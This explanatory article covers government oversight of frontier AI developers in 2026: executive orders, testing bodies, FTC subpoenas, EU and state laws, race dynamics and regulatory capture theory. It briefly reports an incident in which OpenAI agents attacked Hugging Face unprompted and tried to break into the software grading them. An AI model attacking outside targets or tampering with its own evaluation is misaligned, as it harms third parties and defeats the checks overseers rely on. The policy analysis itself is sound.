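# Government oversight of frontier AI developers: regulatory capture, cartel risk and the timing of rules

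## What is being argued about, and who oversees AI developers now?

Government oversight of frontier AI developers is the work public bodies do to find out what these companies are doing, and to make them change it when the public is at risk. A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. American companies often named are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. People disagree about how much of this work governments should do, how much they can safely leave to the companies, and whether anyone should trust officials with the powers that serious oversight would need.

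Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "the most capable", and they have chosen different ones. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at a lower threshold, 10^25 operations. Under a US executive order of June 2026, officials use a classified test to decide whether a model is capable enough at cyber operations to qualify.

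Oversight varies in strength. Officials may ask a company for information, test its models, inspect its premises and records, fine it, or block a release. A request achieves little if the company may decline it, so it matters whether a power rests on law or on a voluntary commitment, which is a public promise that no law obliges the company to keep. Companies often keep such promises, but one that breaks them usually suffers only embarrassment.

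Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees at the public's expense. For example, the members of a town board that licenses taxis might rely on cab owners for figures on demand and meet them every month, and one or two might hope to work for them later. Even if nobody pays a bribe, the board could decide every year that the town has enough taxis while passengers still wait a long time for one.

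A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output, quality, price or innovation instead of competing. Two bakeries on one street might agree not to sell a loaf for less than four dollars, or not to open before eight. The agreement on hours doesn't set a price, but it also deprives customers of the chance to get a better offer from the other bakery. An agreement among AI companies to develop more slowly resembles the agreement on hours, even if the companies' motive is safety, which raises the question of when antitrust law prohibits such a deal.

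Governments can also capture developers. Officials can use oversight, contracts or threats to make companies serve political or other ends that the oversight law was not meant for. This risk is why some people who fear the companies are not reassured by a powerful regulator.

### How the dispute sharpened in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models were responsible for a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that in late September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, still called the attack the company's most serious case of unexpected model behaviour. The models were working as agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on computers by themselves. A large group of these agents attacked targets without being asked to, and tried to break into the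 software grading them. No one was hurt and the economic damage was small.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, took the incident as one of two reasons to change his mind about speed. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a group of agents with the same faults and greater skill could have done catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a lasting network of hijacked computers, and that the damage could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. This is his opinion, and he is extrapolating a long way from an attack that did little harm. His other reason is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer. He concedes that similar though less severe incidents have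 happened at Anthropic.

Amodei proposes pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities, without halting development, so that safety work can keep up. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now thinks researchers could make good use of an extra year or two. His plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order.

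1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing, employee-like access to its staff and systems. The assessors check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to judge the training process as well as the finished model.
2. **Coordination among companies in democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
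3. **Coordination with other governments.** The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, to the extent that this is possible, and face the problem of checking that everyone complies.

Anthropic adopted embedded evaluators immediately and on its own, and Amodei called on governments to require the same of its competitors. He asks for government support for coordination among companies because, he says, some useful forms of it are "legally challenging". Governments would therefore have a role in every part of the plan: requiring evaluators at companies that don't volunteer for them, giving legal cover to companies that want to agree on limits, and negotiating abroad.

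Anthropic has a financial stake in this debate. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, an article about an earlier Amodei essay, notes that the company filed a draft for a stock market listing in early June 2026 and had just released a new model when the article appeared. A general slowdown would cost Anthropic some revenue but would also hold back its rivals, and Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture. None of this makes his argument wrong, but the case for a rule should not rest solely on the word of a company that may gain from it.

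Altman, whose company competes directly with Anthropic, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India. Musk, another competitor, endorsed the call but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold new capabilities back from the public. President Donald Trump called warnings about AI a "HOAX" in September, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He has an interest of his own, since he regards the industry as critical to global competition and as an engine of the American stock market, according to an Associated Press article carried by WPXI. The public seems closer to Amodei. In a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over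 safety incidents*, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

### What the American government may do

No federal statute requires a frontier developer to submit a model for testing before release. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets out a procedure for giving the government early access to some models (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). In outline, several agencies build a classified set of tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals intelligence agency, then decides which models pass the threshold and so become "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model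 still in development will qualify. If so, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners.

The order says "may", so submitting a model is voluntary. The review can last at most thirty days, so a two-day review would satisfy the order. It takes place before release to selected partners, which need not be on the same date as release to the public. Under one clause, nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models* (2026) reports that Altman said the order "gets the balance right" and that Google and Anthropic also welcomed it, which suggests that they did not think it onerous.

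Within weeks, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. In late June the White House was still pressing one major developer, Meta, to join, as Hale (2026) reports in *We hope to sign the agreement soon*.

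Outsiders cannot easily judge the rest. The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it disclosed neither the document nor the measures it would use (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the text on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside equipped to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers' money, assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. Keeping the tests secret is defensible, since a published test of hacking skill might help hackers,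 but it is harder to see why the procedure should be secret too.

The government has not always relied on voluntary cooperation. The Congressional Research Service briefly mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, but names no legal basis for the demand. In practice, Washington seems to have done something very close to blocking a model, which the executive order alone would suggest it cannot do.

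The specialist testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center is industry's main point of contact in government, makes voluntary agreements, and helps companies develop voluntary standards. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI provide for access to major new models before and after release. ExecutiveGov's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* records further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Reuters reported that the details of these agreements later disappeared from the department's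 website.

CAISSI is also very small, with $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026 published in Spanish as América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. The centre hired a director in April and dismissed them within days. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

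In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, The Information reported (summarised by Reuters in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). Two former officials then told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff will soften or bury the centre's findings out of deference to the industry. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, but outsiders would find it hard to tell because the centre no longer publishes.

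The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can compel companies to provide information. In 2024 it ordered five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to explain their investments and partnerships within 45 days. In October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* reports that the agency intends to question senior executives under oath and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. Such investigations can end in civil penalties. But a consumer protection agency mostly acts after something has gone wrong. The FTC has no programme for testing models before release, and it would have to show that something like the Hugging Face attack, whose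 victim was another company, fell under a law about deceiving or mistreating consumers. As of early October, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation.

The newest federal body is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, days after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes the announcement. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group with three other officials, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, reviews how agencies learn of AI failures, and has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend the federal government's role in oversight. The announcement gave it no power to fine or block anyone. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers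 of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the group's members met the companies in December and set dates for hiring auditors.

Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, is one of the group's leaders. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* observes that the Force seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulation. Ferguson therefore helps promote the industry while leading the agency that is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, its two best-known start-ups.

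### Brussels, London and the states

The European Union has gone furthest in law. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate models with access to their source code, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a developer that ignores the request. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has more money than CAISSI but is in a similar legal position, because it relies on developers' permission to test their models.

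American states have acted before Congress, where in December lawmakers had still not agreed on the core of a federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. State attorneys general can also use ordinary consumer law, as eight did when they sued OpenAI in October.

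| Overseer, December 2026 | Request information | Test models | Inspect | Fine | Block a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |
| Agencies acting under Executive Order 14409 (US) | By agreement | By agreement, for up to 30 days | No | No | Not under the order |
| FTC (US) | Yes, by compulsory demand | No testing programme | Documents and sworn testimony | Civil penalties in some cases | Can sue to stop an unfair or deceptive practice |
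| Super Intelligence Force (US) | Coordinates and advises | No | No | No | No |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |
| AI Office (EU) | Yes, by compulsory demand | Yes | Access to the model, including source code | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
| California | Compulsory publication and incident reports | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
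| New York, from January 2027 | Compulsory publication and incident reports | No | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |

An office in Brussels has the broadest legal powers in the table, but the companies that matter most to its work are in the United States. There they face a very small testing centre that needs their consent to test, a consumer protection agency that can issue subpoenas, and state laws that mostly require them to document what they do. The argument is over who should oversee these companies and with what powers.

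Whoever oversees AI developers will need oversight too. The American arrangements already include a secret standard applied by whoever wrote it, a testing centre that has gone quiet while its staff move closer to the president, and the suspension of a model with no published legal basis. Some of these seem to give the industry a chance to influence oversight, while others seem to give politicians that chance.

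The argument is also about how soon rules are needed. Amodei is worried about what could happen within 6 to 12 months from September 2026. A careful law that takes three years will come too late if he is roughly right. If he is badly wrong, a rushed law may give lasting power to the wrong people without any benefit.

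## Why might governments need a strong role?

Supporters of a strong government role make five arguments that are easy to confuse but justify different powers. For example, someone could agree that developers should report accidents to officials and still deny that officials should be able to block a model.

### Harm to outsiders

A developer earns the income from a new model but pays for only part of the damage the model may do. Economists call the rest an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction. A tannery that empties its vats into a river saves on disposal, while the villages downstream lose their drinking water. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the harm likewise fell on an outside party.

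*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), first circulated in 2023, is an early statement of this argument. Its 25 authors, most of them academics and a few with ties to AI companies, feared that developers would take the rewards of AI while "leaving society to deal with the consequences". They had in mind large-scale cybercrime, easier access to pandemic pathogens and, at the extreme, people permanently losing control of AI systems. A company deciding whether to spend another three months on safety tests will count its own lost sales in full, but it has much less reason to count these wider harms.

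This argument doesn't on its own require a regulator. A government could let victims sue, so that the company has to bear their losses. Critics of regulation think that would be enough.

### The race between developers

Even managers who care about people outside their company may feel unable to slow down, because a less careful rival could take their customers and investors. Bengio and colleagues warned that, without breakthroughs in safety research, developers would have to either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors willing to take more risks.

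Two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or to race. The points are invented and stand for everything a company's owners care about.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by being careful. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither developer is greedy or reckless.

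Suppose a government penalizes every company that races. Racing gained a company exactly one point in each case, so any penalty above 1 reverses the choice. With a penalty of 1.5, a company that races while the other is careful gets 2.5 instead of the 3 it would get by being careful, and one that races against a racer gets 0.5 instead of 1. So both companies are careful and get 3 each, and neither is penalized. A company could therefore sincerely ask for a rule that binds it, although critics suspect that such requests are meant to protect incumbents. According to the French technology site Clubic, Roger Alford, a law professor and former senior antitrust official, thinks the developers want legal protection for slowing down together because they don't want to do so alone.

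The result depends on generous assumptions, including that the regulator catches every racer. If it catches only a quarter of them, the penalty has to exceed 4, which is everything a lone racer earns.

The regulator must also be able to tell which companies are racing. Suppose it penalises half of the companies that race and, by mistake, 30% of those that are careful. Racing then raises a company's chance of a penalty by only 20 percentage points, so the penalty has to exceed 5. If the regulator can't tell the two groups apart at all, no penalty will deter racing. Telling them apart is a serious problem in practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, show how hard it is to write a definition based on the computing power used to train a model. OpenAI's o1-mini was a small model, almost certainly below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations,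 yet it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Lawyers would also have to decide whether to count computing power spent on failed training runs, and developers would have a reason to stop just below the threshold.

Finally, the penalty has to apply to both companies, which is the concern behind the objection about China. Suppose B is in a country without the penalty. B still does best by racing, so it races. A would face a penalty of 1.5 for racing, so it is careful. B ends up with 4 and A with 1, whereas without the penalty each would have had 2.

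Companies could also get out of the game without government. Because real companies meet repeatedly, each could promise to be careful for as long as the other is. A company that broke the promise would gain one point in that round and lose one in every later round, so a patient company would keep its word, provided that each could see what the other was doing. Competition law may forbid making such a promise explicitly. The reasoning also fails if a single round can decide all the later ones. Recursive self-improvement might give whichever company races first a permanent lead, leaving the careful company no chance to respond.

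### What only the companies can see

Bengio and colleagues point out that tests can reveal a dangerous ability in a model but can't reliably rule one out, since it may still appear in a slightly different setting. They conclude that developers should carry the burden of proof. Before taking a risky step, a developer would present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that its plans keep the danger within limits the government has set. Bengio and colleagues also want outside auditors to have deep access to models from the start of development, because reports shortly before release come too late.

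Ball and Ramakrishnan add that officials who examine only finished models would miss much of what matters. A foreign government might steal a powerful training method. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. A company might use a model internally, for example to trade on financial markets, without ever releasing it. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company as a whole, much as American law regulates many banks and insurers. As an illustration, they suggest covering any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion in a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. Officials can check a budget more easily than they can decide what counts as a new model, and small companies would be exempt.

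Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn against applying the rules only to models that turn out to be dangerous, because developers would then have a reason not to look for danger. The public now depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks, and they expect that to continue even under strong regulation. Their proposal is tentative. They say that rules for the biggest spenders won't be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many cheaper models, and that they don't have a very good answer to that problem. They also take no position on how strict the rules should be. Ball joined the White House science office after they wrote the paper.

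Officials' lack of knowledge about AI models is a good reason to make companies disclose more and let inspectors in. It is a weaker reason to let officials block a model, since they may know too little to tell whether it is dangerous.

### Binding the unwilling

A voluntary promise binds only the company that makes it, and the companies that volunteer are probably not the ones that most need watching. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) responds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose ruinous fines. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

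Amodei wants law as well as promises. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed treating frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats aircraft. Anthropic had previously backed laws that only required developers to publish their safety procedures and report incidents, because it was unclear what form the dangers would take and a detailed law might have addressed the wrong ones. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, removed that reason for waiting.

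Under the Anthropic CEO's plan, a qualified outside body would test every model above a set amount of computing power in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only on those four grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering.

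The Hugging Face attack the following month exposed a weakness in the comparison with aircraft. An aircraft can't do harm while it is still a design, but OpenAI's agents did their damage while the company was running them for its own purposes. A power to block releases would not by itself have stopped them. Ball and Ramakrishnan's focus on the whole company would cover this case better, as would embedded evaluators.

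Amodei writes that under a fixed list of safety requirements, items that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort, while the list misses some of the biggest risks. Anthropic has seen this happen more than once with its own voluntary policy. A company can rewrite its policy in a few weeks, but Congress may need years to amend a statute.

### Who has the right to decide

Even a careful, honest and well-informed developer would be making choices for people who never agreed to let it, about how much risk of a disaster is acceptable and how fast whole occupations should change. Karpf mainly objects to letting the industry shape its own rules, however good its leaders' intentions. Amodei partly agrees, and wrote in September that "society must have a say" and that slower progress would leave time for public debate. In the June essay he cited the East India Company, a business that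 grew powerful enough to behave like a state, and argued that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI.

If the case for regulation rests on democratic authority, an elected government may legitimately choose to leave the companies alone, even when polls show that the public wants regulation. Trump, for example, won an election and opposes slowing down AI development. Giving officials more power also creates dangers.

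### The case for leaving it to the companies

David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar and now a leader of the president's council of science advisers, replied "go ahead" to Amodei and Altman on 13 September. In the post, which Townhall (2026) reproduces, he argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier and that their lead, by their own account, is widening. If their unreleased models frighten them, he says, they can slow down tomorrow without a new regulator or the antitrust relief that he thinks would let them form a cartel. He adds that developers already have commercial reasons to be cautious, because a developer whose product enabled a devastating cyberattack would face enormous lawsuits, and customers avoid models that behave unpredictably. After the Hugging Face attack, he says, it is "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability.

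Sacks also thinks that an approval system would do harm. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August he called the idea a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and said that the FAA and the Food and Drug Administration take years to approve new products. Amodei's essay lends this worry some support. He writes that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and warns that AI could overwhelm the drug agencies with new candidates. A review of a few weeks would cause much less delay, but it would need enough expert staff, and the American testing centre has very few.

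Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers have a strong incentive to fix agents "that don't do what they ask", because people won't want them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Companies also face liability for harm, and he expects trustworthiness to become one of the main things that distinguish one model from another. As an example, he says Meta held back its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking any competitor to wait. He also calls independent evaluators "industry best practice" and wants more of them (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, likewise thinks companies should pause if they find their product is unsafe and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

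These men have interests too. Sacks advises a president who wants the industry to keep going, Huang sells the chips that developers train on, and Zuckerberg's Meta is, by Sacks's account, behind the two leaders, so a common speed limit might keep it there. Their argument still deserves an answer on its merits. In terms of the game, Sacks and Zuckerberg are in effect disputing the points in the table. If a developer that races already loses more than one point through lawsuits and lost customers, being careful is already its best choice and the government has nothing to add.

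They are probably right about some harms. An agent that deletes its user's files will lose users, so its developer will fix it without prompting from officials. The Muse delay is also evidence against the bleakest version of the race, in which nobody ever slows down alone. But it is only one delay, and Meta alone decided how long it should last. Sacks's point about permission is weaker. Anthropic and OpenAI may have little to fear from the rest of the field, but they still have to fear each other. He suggests that the two agree not to build superintelligence, but such an agreement raises a question under antitrust law.

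Liability works badly when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. Suppose a shortcut in testing would earn a developer $20 billion but carries a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, so the shortcut is bad for society. But a company worth $1 trillion, roughly the valuation that Clubic gives for Anthropic and OpenAI, can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $10 billion. It can therefore expect to profit by at least $10 billion from the shortcut. Even the "hundreds of billions" of damage that Amodei fears from a botnet might be more than a developer could pay, since its shares would fall sharply once it had caused the damage. Lawsuits also come only after the harm, which is too late in the case of a pandemic.

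Customers mainly protect themselves. A fraudster wants an agent that does exactly what he asks, so the pressure that Zuckerberg describes would make the agent better at fraud. Lawsuits help outsiders more, because victims can sue without having bought anything, but they first have to trace the attack and prove who was responsible. Market pressure is weakest on agents that a developer runs internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving a customer, so no customer could have switched to a competitor in time.

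Liability can still be useful. Bengio and colleagues want it alongside mandatory evaluations, and Sacks objects to an approval process that would replace it. A legislature could require tests and still let victims sue a developer that passed them. The European Union will rely more heavily on liability when its strict product liability rules start on 9 December 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. This makes a case easier to win, but a bankrupt company still can't pay the damages.

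### Competition with China

"If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," Sacks said of China in an interview reported in Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. Trump made a similar argument, saying that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). This objection is stronger than the one about markets because no American law can bind a Chinese developer.

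Amodei replies that he wants to slow down, not stop, and only as far as the American lead allows, so a longer lead would give more time. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* says he would protect the lead by selling China no advanced chips, stopping smuggling, and preventing unauthorised distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. Anthropic would benefit directly, since cheap Chinese models threaten its sales. The measures are also hard to carry out. China has kept narrowing the gap despite existing controls, its companies can rent American chips in South-East Asian data centres, and Beijing can retaliate by restricting the rare earths that American weapons need. If the lead is only a few months, it can't provide the extra year or two that Amodei would like.

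How far China would get ahead also depends on how it keeps up now. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that Chinese developers distill American models to stay close behind and make up for their shortage of computing power. To the extent that he is right, slower American progress would leave them less to copy and slow them down too. Nobody outside those companies knows how large that effect would be.

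Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he questions what it would gain by winning. A small lead in models wouldn't be enough for military dominance, which also needs factories, energy and allies. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. The game gives the lone racer 4 points on the assumption that it keeps control of its technology. If that is doubtful, winning is worth less and an agreement is worth more.

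China has shown little interest in Amodei's version of an agreement. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes a hostile response to the September essay from China's commerce ministry. Amodei's hope of cooperating with Beijing is hard to reconcile with his wish to deny it chips. The Toda Peace Institute argues that risks on the scale Amodei describes need oversight that reaches beyond a coalition of democracies. It proposes starting with a United Nations process on verification, but that would be difficult for governments that distrust one another.

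The objection that regulation could give China an advantage applies mainly to rules that slow development, such as limits on how fast companies may improve their models. Requiring companies to report accidents would hardly slow them down, and requiring them to protect their models and training methods from theft would help the United States keep whatever lead it has.

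## How does an industry capture its regulator?

Many people will want to influence officials who can inspect AI developers or block their models, and the developers have the most at stake. The best-known account of how an industry influences its regulator is George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). Stigler, a University of Chicago economist, argued that an industry usually obtains its regulation for itself, and that the rules are "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but most people who use it today have his argument in mind.

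### What an industry wants from the state

Stigler lists four favours that an industry may seek: subsidies, limits on new competitors, action against substitute products (butter producers would like less margarine), and help with fixing prices. He thinks industries usually prefer limits on entry to cash, because a subsidy draws in new companies that take a share of it. American oil import quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share it with every newcomer. A licensing system protects existing companies better. When Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new major airline into the American market since 1938.

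An industry can also use regulation against a rival industry. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were taking short-distance freight from the railroads. Stigler found that weight limits were looser in states where more farmers had trucks, where railroads carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and therefore competed with the railroad.

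An AI regulator might face pressure from other groups as well as developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, media companies, schools and the healthcare industry also have a reason to capture it, because AI threatens their income.

Voters tolerate costly favours to industry because each voter loses so little. Suppose a rule costs 100 million households $5 a year each and brings five companies $80 million each. The country is $100 million worse off, but each household has little reason to fight over $5, while each company could spend millions on lobbyists and still profit. Stigler took the idea that small groups organise more easily than large ones from the economist Mancur Olson, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Frontier AI has only a few leading companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that capture is also easier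 because the technology changes fast and companies know far more about it than officials do.

Sam Peltzman, a colleague of Stigler's, amended the theory in 1976. In his model, politicians need support from consumers as well as producers, so they don't give an industry everything it wants. A regulated price, for example, will usually fall between the competitive price and the monopoly price. Regulation can therefore do the public some good. The model also predicts that an industry will do worse when the public is paying attention, as it might after an accident.

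### How officials come to see things the industry's way

Stigler says little about how capture works inside an agency. In 1991 the French economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole proposed a model in which a company knows its true costs but the legislature regulating it does not. An agency sometimes discovers those costs, and it can either report them or keep quiet in return for a favour.

Suppose a developer says that a safeguard would cost $100 million, and legislators decide that this is too much to demand. An inspector then discovers that the true cost is $20 million, which the legislators would have thought reasonable. If the inspector keeps quiet, the developer saves $20 million, so it can afford to offer the inspector anything up to that amount, perhaps as a well-paid job in a few years' time. The legislature can reward inspectors for reporting such findings, or it can make their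 silence worth less to the developer, for instance by sending a second team to check.

Many officials who would never take such a deal may still come to agree with the industry. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, describe three ways it happens: officials feel that they belong to the same group as the people they regulate, know them socially, or look up to them. An official who has to ask a company how its model works may also pick up the company's view of which risks matter.

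Industry experts often give policymakers real help, which makes the bias in their advice hard to remove. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues about a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave lawmakers useful expert advice mixed with points that suited their employer.

### What would count as proof?

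People can suspect capture behind almost any decision they dislike, so a standard of proof helps. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) say that anyone who alleges capture should state what the public interest required, show that the policy departed from it in the industry's favour, and give evidence that industry pressure caused the departure.

Much of the best-known evidence for regulatory capture falls short of proving it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president against trying to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older it got, the more it would take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often cited the letter as proof that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected to happen. They also doubt the economist Kip Viscusi's account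 of limits on cotton dust in factories. Large textile companies stopped asking for changes once they had complied, and Viscusi inferred that they now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. But the rule could also have lasted because American laws are hard to change or because the public liked it.

According to an article in ProMarket, research on capture also lacks accepted measures and qualified auditors who could apply them without bias.

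New York's RAISE Act shows how hard the standard is to meet in AI policy. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the bill, as it stood in late 2025, would have prohibited the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future, an industry-backed political group, attacked the bill and began a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat its sponsor, Alex Bores. The final law gives the state no power to block a model.

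The resulting law is weaker than the bill, which is what part of the industry wanted. To show capture, a critic would still have to argue that the ban would have served the public, which opponents of approval systems deny. The critic would also need evidence that industry pressure caused the change, since the governor might have preferred a law closer to California's.

It is also hard to tell whether the federal government's voluntary testing scheme is a result of capture. The scheme suits developers, but President Trump has his own reasons for leaving them alone and might have chosen it without any lobbying.

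Accusations of capture can also be self-interested. Carpenter and Moss observe that people who allege capture often want to abolish the agency rather than repair it. Wei and colleagues question whether some companies are sincere when they accuse others of seeking capture, because the accusation can help the accuser resist rules it dislikes.

### What researchers have found in AI policy

Industry pressure may produce strict rules that keep competitors out, as Stigler expected, or rules too weak to protect the public, or no rules at all. Carpenter has used the term "corrosive capture" in connection with the weakening of regulation. The difference matters because the fear that regulation will protect incumbents is a reason to want less of it, while the fear that industry will weaken it is a reason to want more.

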